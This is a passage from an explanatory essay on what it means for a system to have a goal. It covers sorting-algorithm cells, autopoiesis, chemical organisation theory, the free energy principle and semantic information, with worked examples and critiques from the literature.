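If sortedness falls by 10 points and then rises by 12.4, the score is 0.24. That was the average for bubble cells when none were frozen, and it rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three frozen cells. The score rose less for insertion cells, from 1.10 to 1.19, and showed no clear trend for selection cells. Zhang and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the arrays were not just wandering at random. But a higher score with more frozen cells doesn't show that the backward steps helped the array get past them, and the traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same trend.

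The other regularity was that cells with the same rule clustered together during sorting and separated again by the end, although no cell could detect another's rule. Zhang and colleagues had mixed cells with different rules at random, so at the start about half of all neighbours had the same rule. For comparison, they also ran arrays in which the two types had different labels but the same rule.

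| Mixture | Highest share of like neighbours | Same, with identical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The comparison arrays also rose above 0.5, probably because the highest value in a long run partly reflects chance fluctuations. The effect of the rules is therefore between 0.04 and 0.12, much smaller than the full rise from 0.5.

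Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells cluster because some are faster than others. Arrays of selection cells needed about 1,100 swaps, against about 2,450 for bubble cells and 2,480 for insertion cells. In a mixed array, the fast cells arrive first and sit next to each other until the slow ones catch up and move in between them. To test this, the experimenters used only the numbers 1 to 10, so that cells with equal numbers could stay clustered after sorting. Clustering lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection cells, at 0.65 with bubble cells and 0.70 with insertion cells. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked early. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed can explain this pattern.

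They also suggest that the arrays aim for a particular degree of clustering. This doesn't fit the definition of a goal as a state to which a system returns. With 100 different numbers, the clusters disappear as the array reaches its final state. With repeated numbers they remain, but only because cells with equal numbers never swap. If somebody shuffled the cells within a block of equal numbers, nothing would bring the clusters back. Clustering is a real regularity that nobody wrote into the system, but it isn't an attractor in either case.

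A better candidate comes from arrays in which one type of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards. These arrays started near 50% sorted and settled at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on the mixture. Neither type's rule specifies a partly sorted state. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether the arrays return to these states after being disturbed.

Some *growing neural cellular automata* recover from damage even though their training included none. These automata are grids of cells that all run the same small neural network, trained so that a single starting cell grows into a chosen picture. The training objective specified the picture but not that the system should restore it. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) explains the recovery in terms of attractors. If training a network to maintain a picture makes the picture an attractor,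 the surrounding basin provides some repair without further training. Training with damage would then widen the existing basin.

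## Goals as the upkeep of a self-producing organisation

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists hold that certain systems have goals because they produce the conditions of their own existence. The first goal of such a system is to keep doing so, and its other goals, such as finding food, derive from that one. A living cell, for example, has to make the enzymes and membranes that carry out its repairs, and it dies if it stops. A cellular automaton can regrow a damaged picture, but it lacks this basis for goals because it does nothing to maintain the computer that runs it.

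### Autopoiesis and precariousness

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea its best-known form in the early 1970s. They called a system *autopoietic*, from the Greek for "self-producing", if it is a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network going. Their standard example was the cell. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* quotes their definition, in which the cell's reactions make molecules that take part in the same network of reactions, and together they form a physical unit distinct from its surroundings. The cell constantly replaces its matter, and even its particular reactions may change, but it lasts only while the network keeps producing itself. They also called such a system autonomous, which, as *Embodied cognition and circular causality* explains, meant that every change it undergoes serves to keep its organisation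 going.

Maturana and Varela at first denied that a living system's upkeep of its own organisation was a goal. As García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, they called living systems "purposeless" and held that aims belong to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in an article published after his death, he and Andreas Weber (2002) argued that life has an "intrinsic teleology". The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo welcomed the change but thought it broke with the original theory. He wanted to start from purely descriptive terms and derive purposes from them.

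The step from describing a self-producing organisation to ascribing a purpose to it usually relies on *precariousness*. The parts of a precarious system decay or stop working unless other parts renew them. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that every structure in an organism works only for a limited period, so other processes have to rebuild it before it fails. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with a glider from the Game of Life.

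A precarious system, unlike a rock, has to keep acting to continue existing. Some courses of events preserve it and others destroy it, so its own existence provides a standard of success and failure.

### Norms without a designer

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use this standard to explain what parts of organisms are for. One established theory defines a part's function as the past effects that explain why the part is there today, usually through natural selection. Its main rival defines the function as what the part now contributes to some capacity of the whole. Mossio and colleagues argue that the two coincide in a self-maintaining system. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body in turn keeps the heart alive. Pumping therefore helps to explain why the heart still exists, and it is also what the heart contributes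 to keeping the body alive.

The standard for each part can be quite specific. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), note that the other organs depend on the heart pumping at a certain rate. What each part should do also varies with the state of the rest. For example, somebody who has hardly breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. These norms follow from how the parts depend on one another, so nobody has to write them down.

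The organisational view handles faults better than the attractor account. A thermostat set to 20 °C whose sensor reads five degrees too low keeps the room at 25 °C, which the attractor account treats as the thermostat's goal. Under the organisational view, the thermostat has no goal of its own, because it lasts just as well at 25 °C as at 20 °C. The setting on the dial is the owner's goal. The view therefore doesn't recover the written goal from outside, and its holders don't think it should.

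The kind of self-maintenance that Mossio and Bich (2014) describe in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* requires the effects of a system's activity to help determine the conditions of its own existence, through a network of constraints that depend on one another. *Genealogies of organizational closure* defines a *constraint* as something that acts on a process while staying relatively unchanged over the relevant period. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Over a longer period the enzyme wears out, and the cell needs other constraints to produce a replacement. *Closure of constraints* means that the constraints maintain each other in this way.

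### How a goal comes into being

Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, distinguishes between how a system reaches a goal and how a goal comes to exist. Optimisation describes how a system reaches a goal. A good chess player, for instance, adopts intermediate goals such as a strong position, but these serve a goal already set by the rules of chess. Before life began, there was no organism for a goal to belong to. Veloz argues that most formal definitions of emergence don't help here because they compare a system before and after something emerges, which assumes the system already exists.

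Veloz starts instead with a list of all possible reactions between components, without marking out any of them as a system. Some collections of components can persist by replacing what they use up. Veloz calls such a collection a system and says that its most basic goal is "to be a system". The same calculation identifies both the system and its goal, which addresses the difficulty that the two may arise together.

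### Chemical organisation theory

The calculation comes from *chemical organisation theory*, which Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio set out in *Chemical organization theory* (2005). The theory begins with a set of *species*, or kinds of component, and a set of *reactions*. Each reaction uses up certain numbers of some species and produces certain numbers of others. The species are usually molecules, but they can also be animals or goods in an economy.

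For any set X of species, let R_X be the reactions whose ingredients all belong to X. The set X is *closed* if these reactions produce nothing outside X. To close a set, one adds the products of its reactions, then the products of any reactions this makes possible, and so on until nothing new appears.

A closed set may still run out of something. To check for this, one writes down the *stoichiometric matrix* S, with a row for each species and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of units that the reaction produces of that species, minus the number it uses up. A *process* v says how many times each reaction occurs. If x lists the amounts at the start, the amounts afterwards are

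x + Sv.

The set X is *self-maintaining* if there is a process that

- runs every reaction in R_X, so that vᵢ > 0 for each of them, and runs no others;
- leaves no species in X with less than before, so that (Sv)ⱼ ≥ 0 for each of them.

An *organisation* is a set that is both closed and self-maintaining.

If the test did not require every reaction to run, a set could pass because the reactions that damage it were left out. Veloz calls a set that passes with only some of its reactions running *weakly self-maintaining*. He considers this unrealistic, since a reaction that can happen should be expected to happen at some point.

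### Two small networks

The chemical network introduced earlier, in which a turns into b while b and c turn into each other, has the following matrix.

| | a → b | b → c | c → b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| c | 0 | +1 | −1 |

If the three reactions occur v₁, v₂ and v₃ times, then

- a changes by −v₁,
- b changes by v₁ − v₂ + v₃,
- c changes by v₂ − v₃.

The set {a,b,c} is closed, because the reactions produce only b and c. It is not self-maintaining, because v₁ has to be positive and a then decreases. It would count as weakly self-maintaining, but only if a never turned into b.

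Without a, only the last two reactions remain. Keeping b from decreasing requires v₃ ≥ v₂, and keeping c from decreasing requires v₂ ≥ v₃. Both hold if v₂ = v₃, so {b,c} is an organisation.

In the earlier vessel, b converted twice as fast as c, and 30 units of a became 10 of b and 20 of c. In one process with this result, a turns into b 30 times, b into c 50 times and c into b 30 times. The changes are −30 for a, 30 − 50 + 30 = 10 for b and 50 − 30 = 20 for c. From then on, b turns into c as often as c turns into b, as self-maintenance requires.

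The other network, also from Busseniers and colleagues, has two reactions: two units of a combine into one b, and one b turns into one a. The set {a,b} is closed, and its reactions produce everything they use up, so it may look as stable as {b,c}. But self-maintenance requires

−2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0 for a, and v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0 for b.

The first inequality gives v₂ ≥ 2v₁ and the second gives v₁ ≥ v₂. Together they require v₁ ≥ 2v₁, which is impossible if v₁ is positive. For example, eight units of a become four of b, then four of a, two of b, two of a, one of b and finally one of a, which has nothing to combine with.

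Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio call a set like {a,b} a *semi-organisation*. Such a set produces each species it uses up, but not necessarily in sufficient amounts.

### What an organisation guarantees

The main theorem is that when the amounts of all species in a network have stopped changing, the species still present form an organisation. Under the usual assumption that a reaction runs whenever all its ingredients are present, all the possible reactions are running and no amount is falling, so the set is self-maintaining. It is also closed, because a reaction that produced an absent species would make the amount of that species rise. Later work extended the result to most regular cycles.

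The converse is false, as *Synergy and Complementarity* (2026) notes: a set can be an organisation without settling down. An example from Busseniers and colleagues has a catalyst c that helps a to copy itself, while a also decays. Running both reactions equally often preserves a, so {a,c} is an organisation. If copying happens at rate k₁ac and decay at rate k₂a, the amount of a changes at the rate

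(k₁c − k₂) × a.

With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the amount of a stays constant only if there are exactly 2 units of c. With 1 unit of c, a dies out, and with 3 it grows without limit. Being an organisation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a steady state.

The theory is still useful because it lets an observer narrow the search for lasting systems to a list of candidates without knowing how fast any reaction runs. Testing whether one set is self-maintaining is a standard problem in linear programming. Finding all the organisations of a network is harder, but Veloz (2019), in *The Complexity-Stability Debate, Chemical Organization Theory, and the Identification of Non-Classical Structures*, reports that algorithms can handle networks of hundreds or even thousands of species.

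### Perturbations, actions and goals

Busseniers and colleagues use this framework to define goal-directed behaviour. A *perturbation* is any influence on the system, an *action* is the system's response, and the *goal* is whatever stays stable enough throughout for an observer to recognise it. They compare a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind. An observer can find the boat's goal by looking for what its courses under different winds have in common.

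Perturbations, actions and goals can each involve three kinds of change.

| What changes | Perturbation | Action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: the amounts of the species | Something outside raises or lowers the amount of a species already present | The amounts change as the reactions run | A new end state |
| Process: how often reactions occur | The temperature rises | The system speeds up or slows down a reaction | A new pattern of behaviour |
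| Structure: which species and reactions exist | A new species invades | The system learns a new behaviour | A new form of organisation |

In the paper's simplest example, a quantity a is supplied at a constant rate k₁ and decays at a rate k₂a, so it settles at k₁/k₂. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0.5, it settles at 20 units. If somebody adds 10 more, only the state changes, and the amount returns to 20. If decay becomes twice as fast, the process itself changes, and the amount settles at 10 instead. The tendency to settle persists through both changes. If the supply stops, a disappears.

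In the network of b and c, adding material changes the total but not the ratio, so a species that depends only on this ratio can settle at the same level even when the amounts of b and c change. Suppose that c produces a further species x and b destroys it, with equal rate constants. The amount of x then settles at the amount of c divided by the amount of b, which is 2 both when there are 10 units of b and 20 of c and when there are 20 and 40.

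Veloz adds that an observer can define more specific goals within an organisation, where some species are only maintained while others increase. For example, a metabolism that produces as much biomass as possible maximises one entry of Sv while keeping the others non-negative. The formalism identifies the organisation's upkeep but not which entry to maximise, so an observer has to find any further goal in another way.

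### From upkeep to a glass of ginger ale

Many things an animal does are only remotely connected to staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama account for these by arranging goals in levels, with self-maintenance at the top and simple coordinated movements at the bottom. Each goal in between is a means to one above it and has its own means below it.

In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop and finally gets the drink at a café. The glass isn't in the kitchen cabinet but turns up by the sink. The goal has the logical form

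(refrigerator or pantry or shop or café) and (cabinet or sink).

An empty refrigerator rules out one way of getting ginger ale, but the guest still has the goal of getting it. If all four sources had failed, the guest would have had to give up on ginger ale and look for another way to meet the higher-level goal it served, which might be quenching a thirst or feeling at ease among friends.

Barandiaran and Rama think of a goal as a temporary attractor that dissolves when the agent satisfies it. They reject the simpler view that goals are just attractors, because whatever state the agent ended in would then count as its goal. The agent could never fail, and its ultimate goal would be to die. They look at the whole course of an action. The goal must shape how the action begins, and the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another means. After failure, the agent has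 to adjust, try something else or abandon the goal in a way that makes sense given its other goals, rather than blindly repeat the same movement.

This also helps with the salmon whose home stream has dried up. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a similar case, a migratory bird whose breeding ground has become uninhabitable but still organises its flight. On their account, an action can have a goal it never reaches, because the goal lies in how the bird would respond to obstacles along the way.

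But they don't define these temporary attractors mathematically. The view has an exact formalism for simple chemistry, but so far only a diagram of levels for animal behaviour.

### Autonomy, goal-directedness and agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that writers on the subject often run several different conditions together. They separate four.

| Condition | What it requires | What falls short |
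|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system makes and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | Spontaneous order whose constraints come from elsewhere |
| Goal-directedness | The organisation steers events towards states that support its viability, its capacity to go on existing as the kind of system it is | A goal set by a designer, or mere settling into equilibrium |
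| Agency | The system uses a structure of its own making to adjust its dealings with the environment in advance | Feedback with fixed sensors and a fixed target |
| Open-endedness | The system can remake the range of futures open to it | Adjusting settings within a fixed range |

Self-maintenance alone is therefore not agency, because a system might repair every disturbance after it happens and never act ahead of one. López-Díaz and Gershenson also stress that a system need not meet the four conditions in order. A conventional machine, for instance, can pursue a goal that its designer assigned without having any autonomy.

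By their standard, the network of b and c isn't autonomous, because nothing in it produces the constraints that make its transformations possible. Without that, they say, a chemical cycle is only a loop of transformations. Chemical organisation theory also leaves out space, as Veloz acknowledges, so it captures the self-replacing part of autopoiesis but doesn't require the physical boundary, such as a membrane, that Maturana and Varela did.

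López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest testing for autonomy by experiment. The investigator states which system and time scale the claim concerns, then interrupts something that seems to be one of the system's constraints. The claim gains support if internal processes restore or replace the constraint, and loses support if the system can do without it or if the experimenter or a host organism supplies it. A virus on its own fails the test because it relies on its host's machinery. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their proposed measurements as a first step, not yet a complete experimental programme.

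### The inert chemical

If a vessel contains only an inert gas, R_X is empty, so no reaction produces anything outside the set or uses anything up. The gas therefore meets both conditions and counts as an organisation, even though it does nothing. Veloz calls such a case "a non-reactive organization" in the paper on ecology. The label distinguishes the case but is not a reason for the definition to include it.

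Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio's work suggests a better answer. They consider *flow systems*, in which every species decays or drains away. Formally, each species is given a reaction that turns it into nothing. The inert gas then no longer counts as self-maintaining, because this reaction has to run and nothing replaces the gas it removes. Adding these reactions is a simple way of representing precariousness mathematically.

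But {b,c} fails as well. If b and c decay v₄ and v₅ times, self-maintenance requires

−v₂ + v₃ − v₄ ≥ 0 and v₂ − v₃ − v₅ ≥ 0.

Adding the two gives −(v₄ + v₅) ≥ 0, which is impossible. The pair can replace each other but cannot make up for losses to the outside. To survive decay, a network needs raw material. Suppose a food f keeps arriving, b turns one unit of food into another b, and both drain away. If two units of food arrive while each of the other reactions happens once, neither amount falls, so {f,b} is an organisation. Here b persists only because it makes more of itself.

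Adding decay still doesn't limit the definition to self-producing systems. The food alone also forms an organisation, because the inflow replaces what drains away. *Emergent Complexity in Nuclear Reaction Networks* (2026) applies the same definitions to nuclear reactions in stars, and others have applied them to planetary atmospheres. Busseniers and colleagues accept that the theory represents goals "at an abstract level only", as structures that can persist. They hope to add a measure of entropy and conditions specific to the origin of life. For now, being an organisation seems necessary but not sufficient for having this kind of goal.

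### Goals that conflict

Busseniers and colleagues also describe an organisation from the perspective of a single species, whose goal is to remain present. They treat reactions that use it up as perturbations and reactions that produce it as actions. The goals of different species then conflict, since b has to disappear for c to appear.

They reply that self-maintenance is exactly the condition under which all these goals can be met together. In {b,c}, some process reduces the amount of neither species. The inequalities show why no such process exists in the network where two units of a make one b. Self-maintenance is a clear test of whether the parts can coexist, but it doesn't determine how a system should trade one part off against another. A mixture with 10 units of b and 20 of c and one with 1 and 29 both contain both species, and only the reaction rates determine which mixture lasts.

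Goals that work against survival are a more serious problem. People smoke, for example, and Pacific salmon die after spawning. Busseniers and colleagues concede that survival isn't always the overall goal and that some goals are independent of it or opposed to it. They say only that a system usually makes its goals somewhat coherent.

Barandiaran and Rama have a more developed answer, because the organisation at the top of their hierarchy is a way of behaving as well as a living body. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed, since each repetition strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make the next one likely. The habit therefore maintains itself and has a norm of its own. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a web of habits can form an identity that an agent acts to preserve. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* applies this idea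 to bad habits and addiction. On this view, a smoker's craving can be a real goal that helps maintain the habit while damaging the body.

This allows for self-destructive goals, but it weakens the claim that self-maintenance explains them. If the body, a habit and a person's whole way of life each maintain themselves, "the system's upkeep" doesn't identify a single goal until someone specifies the system. The salmon's spawning is even harder to explain, because it serves neither the fish's body nor, for long, its habits. One could say that spawning maintains the lineage, but then the self-maintaining system is no longer the fish.

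### Candle flames and plasmas

The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so the flame helps to produce the conditions of its own existence. Requiring a system to be far from equilibrium does not exclude the flame. Proponents of the organisational view have responded to this problem in several ways.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard accepts that the flame maintains itself but calls this *simple* self-maintenance. As Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Life as Plasmas*, a flame can't change what it does to find better conditions. A bacterium can switch between running and tumbling as conditions change, which Bickhard calls *recursive* self-maintenance. Mossio and colleagues require the organisation to be *differentiated*, so that distinct parts contribute to its upkeep in distinct ways. They point out that nobody assigns functions to the parts of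 a hurricane. López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that flames are autonomous, because a flame doesn't make or repair the constraints that sustain it, such as its wick.

These answers set different boundaries. Bickhard's depends on what a system can do when conditions change, while the other two depend on how it is built. Mossio and Bich say that simpler forms of self-determination, including those of self-organising physical systems, remain controversial.

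García-Valdecasas doubts that any such line is enough. He argues that *autocatalysis*, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production, meets the definition of autopoiesis although it has no purpose. Self-organising processes also tend to use up what sustains them, as a candle flame burns its wax. He thinks a real purpose requires a beneficiary, and that a beneficiary arises only when several such processes are linked so that each stops the others from using up what sustains them. Mossio and Bich would agree that a loop of reactions is not enough, since they require constraints that maintain one another. They differ from García-Valdecasas over whether such mutual maintenance already amounts to a good for the system.

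Hinrichs and colleagues describe a case that tests both sides. In a *dusty plasma*, an electrically charged gas containing small grains, the grains can form helical strings. The strings channel the flow of charged particles, and that flow creates the attraction that holds the grains together. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart at once. Hinrichs and colleagues consider this a literal, non-living example of closure of constraints, although Mossio and Bich thought closure outside biology was highly unlikely.

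Hinrichs and colleagues place the plasma between passive physical order and the full closure of an organism, and they don't claim that it is alive. The strings depend on a voltage and a gas flow that the laboratory equipment imposes. A bacterium also needs energy from outside, but it builds the machinery that captures and directs that energy.

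## Goals as the states a system is likely to occupy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* starts from how likely a system is to be in each of its possible states. This is simpler than working out how a system's parts rebuild one another, which an observer must know to judge whether a cell or a plasma maintains itself. Anything that lasts stays within a small part of its possible states. A person's temperature, for example, stays near 37 °C in summer and winter. On this view, a system prefers the states it usually occupies, so a probability distribution can replace a utility function.

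In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many theories in biology describe what things must do in order to exist. They call the free energy principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. That principle lets a physicist calculate the path of a thrown ball, but it doesn't tell anyone how to throw one. Experiments can refute a particular model built on the free energy principle, but not the mathematics.

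### From probability to preference

The *surprisal* of a state x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the state's long-run probability, so rare states have high surprisal. Friston and colleagues consider systems at a *steady state*, where this distribution no longer changes. Apart from random disturbances, the motion of such a system has two main parts. One leads towards states of lower surprisal, and the other circulates among states of equal surprisal. They treat low surprisal as high value. They reason that likely states are by definition characteristic of the system, so a system that drifts towards them looks as if it is seeking what it values.

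Suppose that something pulls a room's temperature T towards a value m at rate k, while random disturbances of strength σ push it about:

dT/dt = −k(T − m) + σ × noise.

The disturbances add σ² to the variance of T per unit of time, and the pull removes 2k times the variance. These effects balance when the variance is σ²/2k, and T then follows a bell curve with mean m. If m is 20 °C, k is 0.5 per hour and σ is 1 °C per square root of an hour, the variance is 1. The room spends about 68% of its time between 19 °C and 21 °C. The surprisal is

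(T − 20)²/2 + 0.92,

which is lowest at 20 °C, so an observer would read 20 °C as the goal.

If a thermostat set to 20 produces this curve, the method has identified the goal written into the thermostat without looking inside it. But like the attractor account, the method gives the wrong goal if the thermostat's sensor is faulty.

### A bead on a spring

The same equation describes a bead on a spring in a thick liquid. The liquid's molecules jostle the bead, the spring pulls it back to its resting place, and its position follows the same bell curve. Like the marble in the bowl, the bead hardly seems to have a goal. The curve also doesn't show how quickly a system corrects its errors. For example, with k = 2 and σ = 2, the variance is again 1, although the pull is four times as strong.

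Defenders of the principle can reply that a bead is too simple to count. Friston and colleagues define a thing by its boundary, which they find by sorting all the variables into four groups. In a single cell, the *internal* states are those inside the cell, the *sensory* states are those of its surface, and the *active* states are those of the filaments beneath the surface that move it. Everything else is *external*. Internal and external states never influence each other directly. The sensory and active states form a *Markov blanket* if, once we know them, also knowing the external states would not help us predict the internal ones.

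With a Markov blanket, each sensory state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two and treat the internal state as a belief about the external states. The joint distribution over external states and the system's own states serves as its *generative model*, which specifies how causes in the world relate to their effects on the system. *Variational free energy* is the surprisal plus a term for the error in the belief, which is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. An animal that is too hot can reduce its free energy by inferring that it is hot or by moving into the shade.

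Friston and colleagues say that their construction applies straightforwardly only when internal and active states each outnumber the sensory ones. This rules out the bead, which has no internal states, but a requirement about the number of variables has no obvious connection with purpose. They also note that the mathematics is symmetrical. If we swap the labels, the external states can be described as tracking the internal ones, so a room would infer the state of its thermostat as much as the thermostat infers the state of the room.

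Friston and colleagues also ask what separates people from things like candle flames. They suggest that living things are *precise particles*, which are large enough for random disturbances to average out and therefore respond predictably to their surroundings. But precision does not single out living things. Chilling the liquid around the bead would make the bead more precise too, and by their own account precise particles are simply things that obey classical mechanics, as planets do. Friston and colleagues go on to look for a further difference, which they find in planning.

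### How far ahead a system looks

A system that plans has to score futures that haven't happened yet. Its *expected free energy* for a plan is the sum of two quantities. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. *Risk* is the gap between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers:

risk = Σ Q(outcome | plan) × ln [Q(outcome | plan) / P(outcome)],

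where Q gives the predicted probabilities and P the preferred ones.

Take a woman with a cup of hot tea who is deciding whether to add milk. Let her preferred probabilities be 0.9 for drinkable tea and 0.1 for tea that is too hot, and suppose she can always tell which she has, so that ambiguity is zero. If she expects the tea to be drinkable with probability 0.2 without milk, the risk of leaving it alone is

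0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 nats.

If milk raises the probability of drinkable tea to 0.9, the risk of adding it is 0, so she adds it. A plan that made the tea drinkable for certain would have a slightly higher risk, 0.11, because the aim is to match the preferred probabilities, whereas someone maximising expected utility would choose the certain plan.

The tea drinker example comes from Beni and Friston (2024). *Carving teleology at its joints* proposes grading goal-directedness by the *temporal depth* of a system's model, meaning how far ahead it looks. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature has an end state and follows the same mathematics as other systems that minimise free energy. But its next temperature depends only on its present one, and describing it requires no expectations about the effects of its actions. The woman drinking the tea compares futures that may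 never happen. Beni and Friston write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". They place evolution at the shallow end of the scale with the cooling tea, since natural selection acts only on the organisms that exist now.

This is the best answer to the bead example, and it also helps with the salmon whose home stream has dried up. For a system that plans, a goal is an intended state, which may or may not come about. But this definition no longer derives the goal from how likely the system is to occupy each state. The 0.9 is part of the woman's model, and she could have the same preference even if her tea had always been too hot.

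An observer therefore needs a way to find out what a system's model is. In simulations, researchers write it themselves. Friston and colleagues describe a simulated arm in whose model the fingertip is drawn to one point after another. The simulated world contains no such points, only joints that obey Newton's laws. The arm produces something like handwriting because it moves to make its predictions come true. This shows how a preference can drive behaviour, but the researchers wrote the preference in, much as Shannon wrote f(P). Beni and Friston illustrate their scale with examples but don't explain how to measure the depth of an unknown system's model.

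### Does a boundary give a system beliefs?

Other critics have questioned the mathematics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. One requires that internal and external states don't influence each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent given the blanket's states. They used systems of four variables to prove that neither definition implies the other.

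Two groups of states can have no direct contact and still not be independent given the states that connect them. For example, two friends who communicate only by letter share memories that the letter now in the post doesn't mention, so knowing what that letter says doesn't make what one friend knows independent of what the other knows. Biehl and colleagues also showed that one later set of conditions, which does guarantee independence, links the four groups of states in a chain. Internal states then receive nothing directly from sensory states, which makes the name "sensory" questionable.

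Biehl and colleagues' other main objection was to the claim that internal states encode correct beliefs about the outside. Friston originally argued that the error in the belief has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum, and that the minimum must be zero. Biehl and colleagues replied that if the slope is zero everywhere, the error is constant but can have any value. They constructed systems that satisfy the conditions but whose supposed beliefs are arbitrarily far from the truth.

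Newer versions, including the one Friston and colleagues set out in 2022, attach the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that this avoids their counterexamples, but consider it a different proposal. Since the most likely internal state is calculated from the blanket, they doubt that the belief belongs to the inside of the system.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the newer versions on the simplest suitable systems, in which all influences are linear and weak. The required conditions held in only a narrow range of cases. In general, they required influences across the boundary to be equal in both directions, but organisms depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings.

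Aguilera and colleagues also found a problem in systems that do meet the conditions. The principle describes a system's average motion over all the occasions on which its blanket is in a given state, which can differ greatly from its motion on any one occasion. A child on a swing passes the lowest point leftwards as often as rightwards, so the average velocity there is zero, even though the swing is always moving when it passes. Predicting where it goes next requires knowing where it has just been. Aguilera and colleagues simulated six variables and compared the most likely external state with the course that the free energy equations gave for it. The calculated course wandered off at random, even with very little noise. To a first approximation, the two agreed only if there was no noise and the system observed its surroundings without affecting them.

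Defenders of the free energy principle conceded part of this criticism. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) called the critics' derivations largely correct and agreed that the usual version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on whole histories, or *paths*, would hold more widely.

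Conditioning on whole paths solves the problem of the letters. Somebody who has read the entire correspondence, and knows what each friend knew at the start, can learn nothing more about one friend from the other. Similarly, Friston and colleagues prove that if internal and external states don't influence each other directly, their histories are independent given the blanket's history and the starting point. This fixes the problem with the boundary, but it gives no more reason to infer that likely paths are preferred, because a bead on a spring has likely paths too.

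López-Díaz and Gershenson renewed this objection in 2026, citing the philosophers Kathryn Nave and Jelle Bruineberg. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions, so such a description can't show which of them produce their own boundaries and depend on doing so. López-Díaz and Gershenson keep Markov blankets as a modelling tool but use self-production to make the distinction. Beni and Friston had already accepted some of this objection. They warn against reading the features of such models as literal features of a system, and say that a blanket need not coincide with the edge of an organism.

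### Scrambling what a system knows

Another way to separate the bead from a bacterium is to test whether a system keeps to its usual states because of what it knows about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call the information that a system needs for its own continued existence *semantic information*. They measure the system's *viability* by the negative entropy of its state,

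V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer states. They chose entropy because living states are extremely rare. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system whose probability is spread widely can't have much of it in so small a set.

The test has three steps.

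1. Choose a system, its environment and a period of time, and calculate the system's viability at the end.
2. Go back to the start and pair systems with environments at random, which destroys any correlation between them but changes neither in itself.
3. Let the new pairs run for the same period and calculate the viability again. The loss is the *value of information*.

Rocks moved between fields crumble no faster over a year, so the value of their information is close to zero. The same is true of a hurricane, which is about as likely to be intact an hour after being moved to a different stretch of warm ocean. It is also true of the bead, because the spring pulls it back to the same bell curve whatever correlations it started with. But a bird that remembers where it hid food will probably starve if it is moved to another forest, so its information has positive value. The value can also be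 negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert model an agent that starts in the middle of five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of the five, and the agent knows which, so it holds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It moves towards the food and eats once it is within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a disordered "death" state from which it almost never returns. Scrambling everything the agent knows lowers its viability after five steps by 22.1 bits.

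Not all 2.32 bits matter. If the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat it without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which makes

2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the agent's information bit by bit to find the smallest amount that preserves its full viability. The distinctions that remain indicate the agent's goal. It has to get within one place of the food, but its exact distance beyond that makes no difference.

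A system can gain far more energy from information than it uses to acquire it. Suppose that a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and the system has time to visit only one. At room temperature, the physical minimum energy needed to learn which place it is in is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that one bit, the system gets half a million fewer joules on average.

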